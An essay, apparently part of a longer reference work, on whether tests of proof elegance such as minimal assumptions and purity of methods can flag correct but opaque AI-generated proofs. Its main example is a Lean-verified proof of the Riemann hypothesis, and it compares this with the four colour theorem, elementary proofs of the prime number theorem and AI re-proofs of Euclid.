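# Proof elegance as a test for correct but opaque AI-generated proofs

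## What makes a proof correct, elegant or opaque

Mathematicians call a proof elegant when it assumes little, generalises, is economical and gives insight. They have mostly used the word to praise proofs they could already follow. In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs that a computer can verify but no person can yet explain. The most prominent is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was the best-known open problem in mathematics until November 2026. If such opaque proofs are reliably inelegant, readers could pick them out by testing for elegance.

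### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website about a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the note came with source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, but no paper. Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counts 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files. Alpöge's note gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages. He later called that number a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real one as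 about 60,000.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is a short statement about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the values of s where the function equals 0. The function starts from the infinite sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend from the values of s where it converges to every complex number except 1. The sum also equals a product with one factor for each prime number, so the zeros give information about how the primes are spread. The hypothesis is that every zero other than the easily found ones (−2, −4, −6 and so on) has real part exactly ½. As Maier notes, it sets the best possible limit on the error in a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number.

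Alpöge's code also proves the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions. These are variants of the zeta function in which the terms of the sum have periodically repeating coefficients, and number theorists use them to study one class of primes at a time, such as the primes that end in 7. People often call this wider result the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but the name can mislead because the code does not cover Dedekind zeta functions or automorphic L-functions, which are larger families.

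### What the checks establish

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking such proofs. In Lean, each mathematical statement is a "type", and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Writers, human or AI, rarely build the object by hand. They give short commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify both sides", and Lean expands them into the full object. A small program at the centre of Lean, the kernel, then checks the object step by step and accepts or rejects it, regardless of where the commands came from. Writers also save work by citing Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Alpöge's code builds directly on Mathlib alone.

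Code that Lean accepts can still fail to prove what its author says it proves. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog Xena, listing four questions to ask of any AI-written Lean code. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof passed on all four questions, and declared "full confidence" in it. The mathematicians Sutherland, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also published their own results check by check.

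The statement comes first, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is useless. Buzzard's example is a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the line is false. It compiles as a statement anyway. No proof of it could compile, which means that this particular slip would come to light. A slip that made a theorem easier would not. Mismatches do happen: OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them, by Xena's count, the code does not even state the main theorem of the paper. (OpenAI never claimed that it did.)

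For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small. Well over a year before anyone had a proof, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported on a Mathlib project that included a formal statement of the hypothesis, so nobody could have tailored the definition to a proof. The formal statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes 1 because Lean has to give every function a value everywhere, even at a point where the mathematical function has none. Alpöge's code also proves four theorems whose statements are his own, including the one about Dirichlet L-functions. The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis, so a reader has to check the other four statements directly. Rubinstein publishes all five with an explanation of why they express what they should.

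Next, the code has to compile. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors, and dozens of other people reported the same result. Compiling a proof this large is hard. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's earlier formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long, his machine ran out of memory and he had to borrow one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Compilation shows that the files are complete and that Lean accepts them as they stand. But Lean source can run programs during compilation, so hostile code could in principle tamper with the checking.

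To rule that out, the checkers exported the finished proof to an inert file of about 62 gigabytes and ran other programs over it. One of them, nanoda, is a second kernel, written separately in Rust. It accepted the proof after 28 minutes on Sutherland's machine. Another, con-leche, went through 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. Agreement between kernels matters because a kernel is a program and may have bugs. Buzzard mentions a bug in Lean that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it never accepts a false proof. Unlike most kernels, con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Two of Sutherland's runs, both involving Lean's own kernel, were unfinished when he posted his results on 20 November. A day later, the communities listed that kernel among those that had accepted the proof.

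The checkers also used the same exported file to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's library is the one in Mathlib. They wrote a new file containing only the statements and compared the two files with Comparator, a tool Lean launched in June 2026, and again with con-leche.

The last thing to check for is a hidden assumption. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, and anyone can add one. An author who declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could therefore "prove" it in a single line, and every kernel would accept the result. To rule this out, Sutherland and Rubinstein listed the axioms on which the five theorems depend and found three, all standard in Lean. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second makes related objects equal once they are grouped into classes by that relation. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which allows a member to be picked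 from any nonempty collection.

Together the checks leave no reasonable doubt that the theorem is true, but they do not explain why, because each gives only a yes or a no that would be the same for any valid proof of the theorem. Comparing statements involves only the first line of an argument. Listing the axioms yields the same three for a vast number of otherwise unrelated theorems. The kernel does examine the argument itself, but one step at a time. A person who repeated its work by hand would know that each of 1.4 million items follows from earlier ones, but not which are essential to the idea and which are padding. Rubinstein ran the same kinds of check on a far shorter version of the proof, which appeared five days later, and got the same result.

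Experts who looked for the idea in Alpöge's note did not find it. One told *Quanta Magazine*, for its column *Transformation*, that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

### Hardy's criteria and Erdős's Book

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the English number theorist G. H. Hardy gave the best-known account of what a good proof offers beyond correctness. He took two ancient proofs that he thought beyond criticism and named three qualities in them: unexpectedness, inevitability and economy.

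One of Hardy's two examples was Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by each of them. Any prime that divides this number is therefore missing from the list, so no finite list is complete. The number is unexpected because nothing in the question suggests it, but once it is written down the conclusion is inevitable, and the proof needs only one multiplication and one addition. Hardy disliked proofs that split into many cases and deal with each in turn, and called this one of the duller forms of mathematical argument.

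Paul Erdős used to talk of a Book in which God keeps the perfect proof of every theorem. Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler collected candidates in *Proofs from THE BOOK* (1998), which opens with six proofs that there are infinitely many primes. They admit that they have no definition of what belongs in the Book and can only offer examples. Examples are enough for an anthology, but they don't help someone judge whether the proof in 17 million lines of Lean is a good one.

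The four criteria of few assumptions, generality, economy and insight are an attempt to be more definite. They overlap only partly with Hardy's list, which also includes economy. Hardy valued generality too, but discussed it more as a feature of serious theorems than of their proofs. The four criteria omit his unexpectedness, but this is probably no loss here, since surprise depends so heavily on what the reader has seen before.

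Insight also depends on the reader, but a worse problem is that using it to test for opacity is circular, because a proof that gives insight into its theorem is almost by definition not opaque. The other three criteria could be more useful, because a person or a program can at least begin to assess them without first understanding the proof. Elegance is useful as a test to the extent that those three correlate with insight.

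### What opacity is

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish two notions of proof in *After Math* (2026). A proof in the logical sense is a chain of deductions that a mechanical procedure can check. A proof in the intelligible sense contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on to other experts, connect with what they already know and use to make progress. The two used to come together because nobody could construct an enormously complicated chain of deductions without grasping some of the ideas behind it, but AI has removed that limit. De Toffoli and Duede were writing about OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Riemann code fits their description even better because, unlike the Navier–Stokes result, it came without a manuscript.

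They conclude that an answer without an intelligible proof is not a real solution. In a later article about the Riemann result, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede make shareability, intelligibility and insight part of the definition of a proof. In *What is a proof?*, Benzmüller (2019) starts from nearly the same distinction but reaches a different conclusion. He wants a human-readable argument alongside every formal proof where feasible, but he would keep the formal proof even without one. He cites the Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². A computer settled it with a proof of about 200 terabytes, and a short, intuitive alternative may not exist.

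Much of this disagreement is over who gets to use the word "proof". Both sides accept that the Riemann code establishes its theorem, and that something is missing from it. It is simpler to go on calling it a proof and to give the missing thing a name. An opaque proof, then, is a correct proof from which qualified readers cannot learn why the theorem holds. An explanatory proof shows why its theorem is true as well as that it is true. (Philosophers have competing theories of what that "why" amounts to.)

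A proof can be difficult for beginners without being opaque in this sense. Very few people can follow the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but number theorists can, and they have been learning from it since the 1990s.

Opacity is also different from length, because it depends on whether the argument is available to readers in some form. Anthropic's formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines and Alpöge's code has 17 million, and nobody can read either. But the main ideas of a proof of Fermat's theorem are already in papers that experts have absorbed. Short proofs can be opaque too. Lean has a one-line command that proves a statement by making the kernel carry out a finite calculation. The reader learns that the calculation came out right, but not why. Alpöge's code contains such calculations, and in five files they were so long that one of Sutherland's checkers hit its default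 step limit and needed a higher one.

A proof produced with AI need not be opaque. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results in order of how "digested" they were. All three relied heavily on AI and had Lean proofs. The first, on the Euler equations for an ideal fluid, came with a human-readable paper. The second, on the Navier–Stokes equations, had a technically readable paper and a broadly clear strategy, but still needed proper writing up. The third, the Riemann proof, existed only as Lean code. A month earlier, an AI system had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance away from the line with real part 1. Human experts had already unpacked that proof when Quanta Magazine reported on it in *AI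 Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Tao's word "digested" also suggests that opacity comes in degrees and can lessen over time. Calling a proof opaque describes what experts can learn from it now. Rubinstein and others have started to write out the Riemann argument for human readers, and if they succeed, the theorem will have an explanatory proof.

### The four colour theorem

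Mathematicians have met this situation before. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 with more than a thousand hours of computer time. They showed that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that no two neighbouring regions match.

Appel and Haken started by supposing that some map needs five colours and taking the smallest one that does. They listed more than 1,800 small arrangements of regions and showed that every such map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that any map containing it can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. Smaller maps need only four colours by assumption, so the smallest five-colour map also needs only four, which is a contradiction. A computer checked that the arrangements were reducible because there were far too many to check by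 hand, which makes the proof a prime example of what Hardy disliked.

In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that proofs had traditionally been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could look over the whole proof and verify it. Nobody had surveyed the four-color proof. Confidence in it rested partly on the reliability of a machine, which is an empirical matter, like the reliability of a physicist's instrument. Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem as proved changed what "proof" means. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns people's ability to check a proof and isn't part of what makes something a proof.

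Later events support Teller's view of checking. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in 2005 using the proof assistant Coq, so trust now rests on a small kernel instead of a large special-purpose program. This removed most of the worry about reliability, but it did not address mathematicians' other complaint, that they had learned too little from the proof. The term "surveyability" had covered both complaints, because a person who reads through a whole proof normally gains assurance and understanding from the same reading.

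The four colour proof is only partly opaque. Any graph theorist can explain why a complete list of reducible arrangements would prove the theorem, but nobody can say why such a list should exist, beyond the fact that the computer checked one and it worked. Alpöge's proof was more opaque when it appeared, since experts could not make out its strategy.

### Flags, misses and false alarms

A flag is a test that marks a proof as probably opaque. The flags considered here mark proofs that fail some criterion of elegance. Any flag can err by marking a proof that isn't opaque or by missing one that is.

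| | The flag marks the proof | The flag does not mark the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is opaque | Correct catch | Miss |
| The proof explains | False alarm | Correct pass |

A deliberately crude test for opacity would flag every proof with more than a million lines of Lean. It would catch Alpöge's proof, but it would also wrongly flag the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where the file is enormous but experts know the ideas, and it would miss a one-line proof that triggers a huge calculation.

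A test that marks inelegant proofs as opaque can wrongly mark a proof that explains or miss one that is opaque. These two errors have to be counted separately, because they affect different conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 machine-made proofs are opaque, and that the test marks 60 of those 80 and 5 of the 20 that explain. Of the 65 marked proofs, 60 are opaque, so a mark is strong evidence of opacity. But 20 of the 35 unmarked proofs are also opaque, so a proof that passes is still more likely than not to be opaque. Showing that inelegance is a reliable sign of opacity therefore does not show that elegance is a reliable sign of explanation, or vice versa.

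Whether a proof is opaque also doesn't show whether it is correct. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four colour theorem that readers could follow and that mathematicians accepted for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap in it that nobody could close. Appel and Haken's proof of the theorem was ugly but correct. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a similar contrast. Alpöge's 17 million lines, which nobody could read, passed every check. On the day of their release, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, went online, and about eight hours later word came that readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

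In a formal proof, the kernel finds the errors, and elegance adds nothing to that check. The reader of an ordinary paper has to both find errors and judge elegance, and can easily mistake a pleasing argument for a sound one. The two judgements are hardest to keep separate when a paper comes with Lean code. Torres also reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September does not correspond to the written proof beside it. In that case, the code can certify the theorem while the written argument, the only part a person could learn from, remains unchecked.

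## Minimal assumptions

A proof can assume little by resting on weak axioms, by putting few conditions on the objects it deals with, or by citing few earlier theorems. Mathematicians who praise a proof for assuming little often don't say which of these they mean. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes does all three, but a harder proof may do one and not another, and each has its own tests.

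### Weak axioms

Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from the theorems it cites. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, shows the output for some very small examples. A function that adds 3 to a number depends on no axioms. The law of excluded middle (either a statement or its negation is true) depends on the axiom of choice, from which Lean's library derives it. A function that rounds a whole number up to an odd one depends on three axioms because it includes a short proof that the result is odd.

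The command also reveals unfinished proofs, because Lean fills each gap with a special axiom that appears in the list. Lean's instructions for reading the list describe the three standard axioms as "benign".

The list of axioms a proof depends on is a very coarse measure of how much the proof assumes. Gonzalez (2026) used *gonzalgo*, a program that traces axioms through a library, and found that 324,808 of 532,605 theorems in Mathlib (61%) depend on the axiom of choice. Counts that include definitions are lower. Brasca (2026) gives roughly 55%, and the figures in *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (2026) work out to 36%. Hardly any of the theorems that depend on choice use it in their own argument. Gonzalez traced the dependence to 144 entry points, and all the other theorems inherit it.

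Much of this dependence on the axiom of choice is accidental. Lean's omega command proves simple facts about whole numbers, such as that a − b = 0 exactly when a ≤ b. (Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0.) Omega brings in choice by default, even when it isn't needed. Gonzalez found 280 definitions and theorems that depended on choice only through a replaceable step, nearly all of them because of omega, and removed choice from 275 of them by replacing that step. *Synthetic Differential Geometry in Lean* (2026) reports that even the addition of fractions depended on choice in Mathlib, and describes a modified library in which more than 16,000 definitions and theorems no longer depend on it. These repairs did not change what a reader would call the idea of a proof.

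In set.mm, a large library for the proof assistant Metamath, Gonzalez found that only 1.2% of theorems depend on choice. Part of the gap with Mathlib is due to the foundations, since set.mm includes excluded middle in its logic and doesn't need to derive it from choice. Researchers who care which axioms they use may have to work without Mathlib. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) presents a formal proof that avoids choice, written without Mathlib because the library uses choice so widely that Lean's list of axioms "would then say nothing".

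The axioms used in one proof may not be the ones the theorem needs, because another proof might use weaker axioms. To find out which axioms a theorem needs, logicians use reverse mathematics, a programme that Harvey Friedman started in the 1970s. They begin with a weak base theory, usually one that guarantees the existence of computable sets of whole numbers and little more. They look for an axiom that proves the theorem when added to the base, then try to prove that axiom from the base and the theorem. If they succeed, the theorem and the axiom are equivalent over the base, and no proof of the theorem can replace the axiom with a weaker one.

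For example, the theorem that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit is equivalent, over the usual base theory, to an axiom called arithmetical comprehension. Under this axiom, a set exists for every property of whole numbers that can be expressed by referring only to whole numbers.

Reverse mathematics is a much better way than Lean's list of axioms to find out what a theorem requires. But its result depends only on the theorem, so it can't distinguish a lucid proof of that theorem from an opaque one.

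### Few hypotheses

Hypotheses are easier to test than axioms because you can delete a hypothesis and see whether the proof still works. You can do this by hand for a fact about groups. A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element 1, and an inverse a⁻¹ for each element a, so that a⁻¹a = aa⁻¹ = 1. It is commutative if ab = ba for all a and b.

Suppose a textbook states that in a commutative group, if ab = ac, then b = c. The proof has five lines.

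| Line | What it uses |
|---|---|
| ab = ac | the starting assumption |
| a⁻¹(ab) = a⁻¹(ac) | a has an inverse |
| (a⁻¹a)b = (a⁻¹a)c | associativity |
| 1b = 1c | a⁻¹a = 1 |
| b = c | 1 is the identity |

No line of the proof swaps the order of a product, so it never uses commutativity. Deleting the word "commutative" leaves a correct proof of a stronger theorem that covers every group.

Without the assumption that inverses exist, the second line of the proof fails, and this time the theorem fails too. For example, suppose we multiply whole numbers and keep only the remainder on division by 6. Then 2·1 = 2, and 2·4 = 8, which also leaves remainder 2. So 2·1 = 2·4 although 1 and 4 are different. The number 2 has no inverse here because its multiples all leave even remainders, never 1.

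A weaker assumption would be enough, though. The proof only inverts a, so the other elements don't need inverses. Modulo 6, one can cancel 5 because it is its own inverse (25 leaves remainder 1), even though one can't cancel 2. The theorem doesn't even require a to have an inverse. No whole number is an inverse of 3, but 3b = 3c still implies b = c among whole numbers, because 3(b − c) = 0 and a product of whole numbers is 0 only if one of the factors is.

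The deletion test can also mark a hypothesis as essential when the theorem doesn't need it. A worse proof of the original statement uses commutativity to rewrite ab = ac as ba = ca, then multiplies on the right by a⁻¹. This proof fails without commutativity, but the theorem holds in every group. The test shows only what a particular proof depends on, so showing that the theorem itself needs a hypothesis takes a counterexample, like the one modulo 6.

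Alama (2011), in *Eliciting implicit assumptions of proofs in the Mizar Mathematical Library*, ran the deletion test by machine on the library of the proof assistant Mizar. Mizar lets users attach properties such as commutativity to an operation, then applies them without the proof having to cite them. Alama removed one property at a time and rechecked each item in the library. Removing commutativity from some operation broke the proofs of 14,055 items, or 92,580 including items that rely on a broken one. One lemma used in proving the Jordan curve theorem has a three-step proof but depends indirectly on 113 such properties. Alama gives the same warning that another proof of the same theorem might not need the property.

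Mathlib's maintainers use linters, small programs that check code for bad practices. *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) describes one that finds hypotheses a theorem states but never uses, which the paper calls a very common beginner's mistake. That linter would not help with the group example, because "commutative group" is a single hypothesis in Lean and the proof uses part of it, the multiplication.

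Best (2022), in *Automatically Generalizing Theorems Using Typeclasses*, wrote a Lean program to examine such bundles. It goes through a finished proof, records which structure each cited lemma requires, and proposes the weakest combination that covers them all. One example is the rule (ab)⁻¹ = a⁻¹b⁻¹, stated for ordered commutative groups. The program finds that the proof doesn't use the order and drops it. It keeps commutativity, which the rule needs because in a general group the inverse of ab is b⁻¹a⁻¹. A single pass over about 80,000 definitions and theorems in Mathlib gave 2,877 suggestions, some of them false positives or of little use.

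Best points out that the program inspects only the existing proof. Mathematicians can easily write a proof that assumes more than necessary, especially with powerful automated commands, and finding one that assumes less is a problem for automatic theorem provers. A compromise is to weaken a hypothesis and rerun the same commands to see whether they still prove the theorem in its stronger form. Best thought this would be too slow for a whole library, but three years later Tsyrklevich (2025) did it for Mathlib in *Elab to generalize type classes for theorems*. One of the most common changes was from commutative rings to all rings (systems with addition, subtraction and multiplication), which applied to 37 theorems.

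Some of the weakened assumptions left the theorems covering exactly the same objects as before. Wieser (2025) objected in *Elab to generalize type classes for theorems* that replacing a group with a structure that does not assume subtraction adds no generality if another hypothesis allows multiplication by −1, because subtraction can then be recovered.

A person can learn from doing this process themselves. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (2024) takes a lemma about vector spaces whose proof never divides by a scalar, and tries to state it for scalars from any ring. Lean rejects the first step, which swaps two scalars, so commutativity has to be restored. The last step then fails because it needs the rule that a scalar times a vector is 0 only if one of them is 0, which is close to the rule that made it safe to cancel 3. With both conditions added, Lean accepts the original proof unchanged. Someone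 who has followed this knows what each part of the proof is for, but they learned it from the failures and could not have learned it from the final list of hypotheses.

A famous conjecture usually leaves little room to weaken its assumptions, because mathematicians fix the statement long before anyone proves it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* (2026) applies a deletion test, which doesn't depend on the proof, to the formal statements in Alpöge's Riemann release. It finds that two of the statements, both about Dirichlet L-functions, need a strict inequality, because without it genuine zeros on the line with real part 0 would make them false. In the statement for the zeta function itself, the clause that excludes s = 1 is unnecessary but harmless, because Mathlib assigns ζ(1) a value of about −0.98, so 1 would not count as a zero even without the clause.

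### Few earlier results

A proof can also rely on as little other mathematics as possible. Part of this is removing dependencies that it doesn't use. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) describes a tool called shake that warns when a file imports another file but uses nothing from it. A proof can also avoid advanced theory, but this may not make it easier to understand. The prime number theorem is the standard counterexample.

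The prime number theorem states that the number of primes up to x is close to x/log x, in the sense that their ratio tends to 1 as x grows. Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved it independently in 1896 using complex analysis, the calculus of functions of a complex variable. A formula that goes back to Riemann shows why the theorem holds. It concerns a weighted count of the primes and prime powers up to x, in which each prime p and each of its powers has weight log p. The theorem is equivalent to the statement that this weighted count is close to x. The formula gives the count as x, minus a term x^ρ/ρ for each zero ρ of the zeta function in the strip between real parts 0 and 1, plus some small corrections. For a given x, the size of x^ρ depends only on the real part of ρ. A zero with real part 1 would contribute an oscillating term proportional in size to x, and the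 number of primes would keep swinging away from its expected value. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin showed that there is no such zero.

The prime number theorem in turn implies that fact about zeros, which made it hard to imagine a proof that didn't use them. Mathematicians long believed that an elementary proof, meaning one without complex analysis or the zeta function, was impossible (*A new elementary proof of the Prime Number Theorem*, 2020). Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published such proofs in 1949. In *What is the best approach to counting primes?* (2014), Andrew Granville recounts asking Selberg to define "elementary". Selberg replied that no good definition exists but that the best one may be "what a good high school student could follow".

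They started from a formula of Selberg's, which adds up (log p)² over all primes p up to x and log p · log q over all ordered pairs of primes p and q with pq ≤ x. The total is 2x log x, with an error of at most a constant times x. If the prime number theorem is true, the single primes account for half of this total and the pairs for the other half. But the formula gives only the sum, so the primes could still contribute more than half around one value of x and less around another, with the pairs making up the difference. The rest of the proof has to show that such imbalances die away as x grows. Granville notes that getting rid of the pairs is harder than it looks, and that even the formula took much ingenuity.

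Readers have mostly found the 1949 proof harder to understand than the analytic proof of 1896. Pan (2023), in *An Elementary Proof of the Prime Number Theorem based on Möbius Function*, calls it "intricate", and *Sieve Procedure for the Möbius prime-functions, the Infinitude of Primes* (2010) says that it was less clear than the analytic proof. Both papers introduce new elementary proofs, which is a reason to criticize the old one. But Hardy and E. M. Wright, who present Selberg's proof in their textbook, warn that it "is not easy".

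The elementary proof clearly assumes less than the 1896 proof. *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem* describes an early computer formalisation for which the team chose Selberg's argument because their libraries contained hardly any complex analysis. It also cites work by Cornaros and Dimitracopoulos showing that Selberg's proof goes through in a weak fragment of arithmetic, so the proof assumes little in its axioms as well as in the results it cites. A test that flagged the proof with heavier assumptions would flag the 1896 proof, even though that proof tells the reader more.

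Specialists still follow the elementary proof, and Selberg's formula is an idea in its own right, so the proof is not opaque. Avoiding complex analysis also does not have to be so difficult. Mathematicians have since found other elementary proofs, and the 2020 proof builds on Pafnuty Chebyshev's nineteenth-century idea of estimating how many primes lie between n and 2n. The 1949 proofs may be difficult partly because they were the first of their kind.

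### Purity of methods

Some philosophers think a proof has an advantage if it stays close to its subject. In "Purity of Methods" (2011), Michael Detlefsen and Andrew Arana call a proof topically pure if it draws only on what one must grasp to understand the theorem. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a plausible example, but Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof of the same theorem is not, because it uses topology.

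Detlefsen and Arana argue that the answer a topically pure proof gives lasts as long as the question does. Everything such a proof relies on is part of what gives the question its meaning, so if a mathematician comes to reject any of it, the question changes or disappears together with its answer. Furstenberg's proof that there are infinitely many primes, however, relies on topology. A mathematician who rejected a topological principle it uses would lose Furstenberg's answer but still have the question about primes.

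This is a good reason to want pure proofs, and *Character and object* (2014) adds another: unfamiliar methods can leave out information that mathematicians wanted, as when a proof shows that an object exists but not what it is like. But durability is different from insight. *Visual thinking and simplicity in proof* (2018) reports Arana's observation that mathematicians often find impure proofs simpler. Dirichlet gave an impure proof that if a and d have no common factor, then infinitely many primes have the form a + nd. Any student can understand the statement, but Dirichlet proved it with analysis, introducing the L-functions that appear in Alpöge's code.

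Purity also has more than one meaning. *A Semi-Constructive Approach to the Hyperreal Line* (2022) distinguishes topical purity from elemental purity, which concerns how basic a proof's tools are. It argues that a system of infinitely small numbers is at least as topically pure as the usual one and strictly purer in the elemental sense. A program that traces citations back to the axioms might partly measure how basic the tools are. To assess topical purity, it would also need information about what a theorem means to the people who ask about it.

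In an older example, an impure proof explains a theorem beautifully. Bouleau (2025), in *Desargues and the "trait à preuves"*, traces the debate about purity to a seventeenth-century quarrel between stonemasons and geometers involving Girard Desargues. Desargues's theorem concerns two triangles placed so that the three lines joining matching corners pass through one point. If the matching sides are extended until they meet, the three meeting points lie on a single line.

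By Desargues's theorem, if the lines joining matching corners of two triangles meet at a point, then the three points where matching sides meet lie on a line. The statement doesn't mention a third dimension, but a well-known proof uses one. If the triangles lie in two different planes, matching sides can only meet where the planes cross, which is a line, so all three meeting points are on that line. The flat case follows by lifting one of the triangles out of the page. Hilbert later showed that a proof needs something beyond the basic rules about points and lines in a plane, because the theorem is false in some planes that satisfy all of those rules. A test that penalizes proofs for using ideas absent from the statement would mark the three-dimensional proof as suspect, although it is one of the clearest explanations in geometry.

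### AI proofs of Euclid's *Elements*

AI-generated proofs may tend to rely on different assumptions from human ones. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues had three AI models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, a model received the statement and a list of what it could cite, but no human proof. The list contained Euclid's definitions, postulates and common notions (general axioms, such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other), plus every earlier proposition. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The baseline was Thomas Heath's English translation, with the references it gives for each proof.

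Li and colleagues compared proofs by the overlap in what they cite. They divided the number of items both proofs cite by the number that at least one cites, so a proof that cites A, B and C and another that cites B, C and D score 0.5. The three Opus runs scored about 0.68 against one another on average and 0.37 against Heath. About 40% of the citations in the Opus proofs went to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% in Heath. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". Instructing GPT-6 Astra to prefer mature, already proved propositions made almost no difference.

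The models cited both more foundations and more propositions than Heath did, so their larger share of foundational citations doesn't show that they assumed less. The Opus proofs contain about 3,575 citations per run, compared with 1,889 in Heath's. Based on the percentages, that is roughly 1,400 foundational citations against 250, and about 2,100 citations of propositions against 1,640. A proof that cites a late proposition also depends on everything used to prove that proposition, so going back to the definitions makes explicit what the human proof inherits. Where an AI proof took a different route from Euclid's, 47% of the citations that only the AI proof made were to things the human proof already depended on indirectly.

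Some of the difference also arises because the models had instructions to record every item they used, while Heath often leaves postulates and common notions unstated. By the study's classification, 68% of the Opus proofs follow the same path as Euclid's at a different level of detail, 27% take a different path, and about 5% cite exactly the same items.

Li and colleagues reasonably expect readers to struggle with a proof that repeatedly cites distant results, but they measured citations and did not test whether readers find the AI proofs harder to follow. In the example they single out, the AI proof could be harder or easier to follow than Euclid's. In Proposition 18 of Book V, Euclid proves that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. He argues by contradiction from three earlier propositions. The AI proof cites none of them and works directly from Euclid's definition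 of equal ratios: a is to b as c is to d when, for all whole numbers m and n, comparing ma with nb gives the same result (greater, equal or less) as comparing mc with nd.

In modern notation a direct proof of this kind is short. To compare m(a + b) with nb, subtract mb from both, which leaves ma to compare with (n − m)b. In the same way, comparing m(c + d) with nd reduces to comparing mc with (n − m)d. The assumption about a, b, c and d implies that these two comparisons agree whenever n is greater than m. Otherwise, m(a + b) is greater than nb and m(c + d) is greater than nd, so the comparisons still agree. This proof is at least as clear as Euclid's, and it doesn't assume, as his does, that a certain fourth magnitude exists. Commentators have complained about that assumption since the eighteenth century.

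The comparison uses only one human text. Nobody knows how two good geometers would score against each other if each wrote out all 465 proofs, so it is hard to say how far 0.37 is from ordinary human variation. The 0.68 figure has a similar weakness because it compares one model with itself, although in the study different models' proofs also tended to resemble each other more than they resembled Heath's. All the proofs were in ordinary language, so the results may not carry over to Lean code.

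### What the tests catch

An assumption test is good at finding hidden axioms, unused hypotheses and unnecessary imports. Removing these usually improves a theorem, but it can leave the proof just as hard to understand. When the test compares whole methods, as with the two proofs of the prime number theorem, the method that assumes less can easily be the less illuminating one.

Alpöge's Riemann proof passes the minimal-assumptions test, so this flag misses it. The proof uses three standard axioms, its statement was fixed in advance, and it depends directly on no library except Mathlib. The RH atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), lists Galois representations and other machinery far from the zeta function among the proof's tools. A purity test would therefore flag it, but the same test would also have flagged Dirichlet's proof.

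## Generalisability

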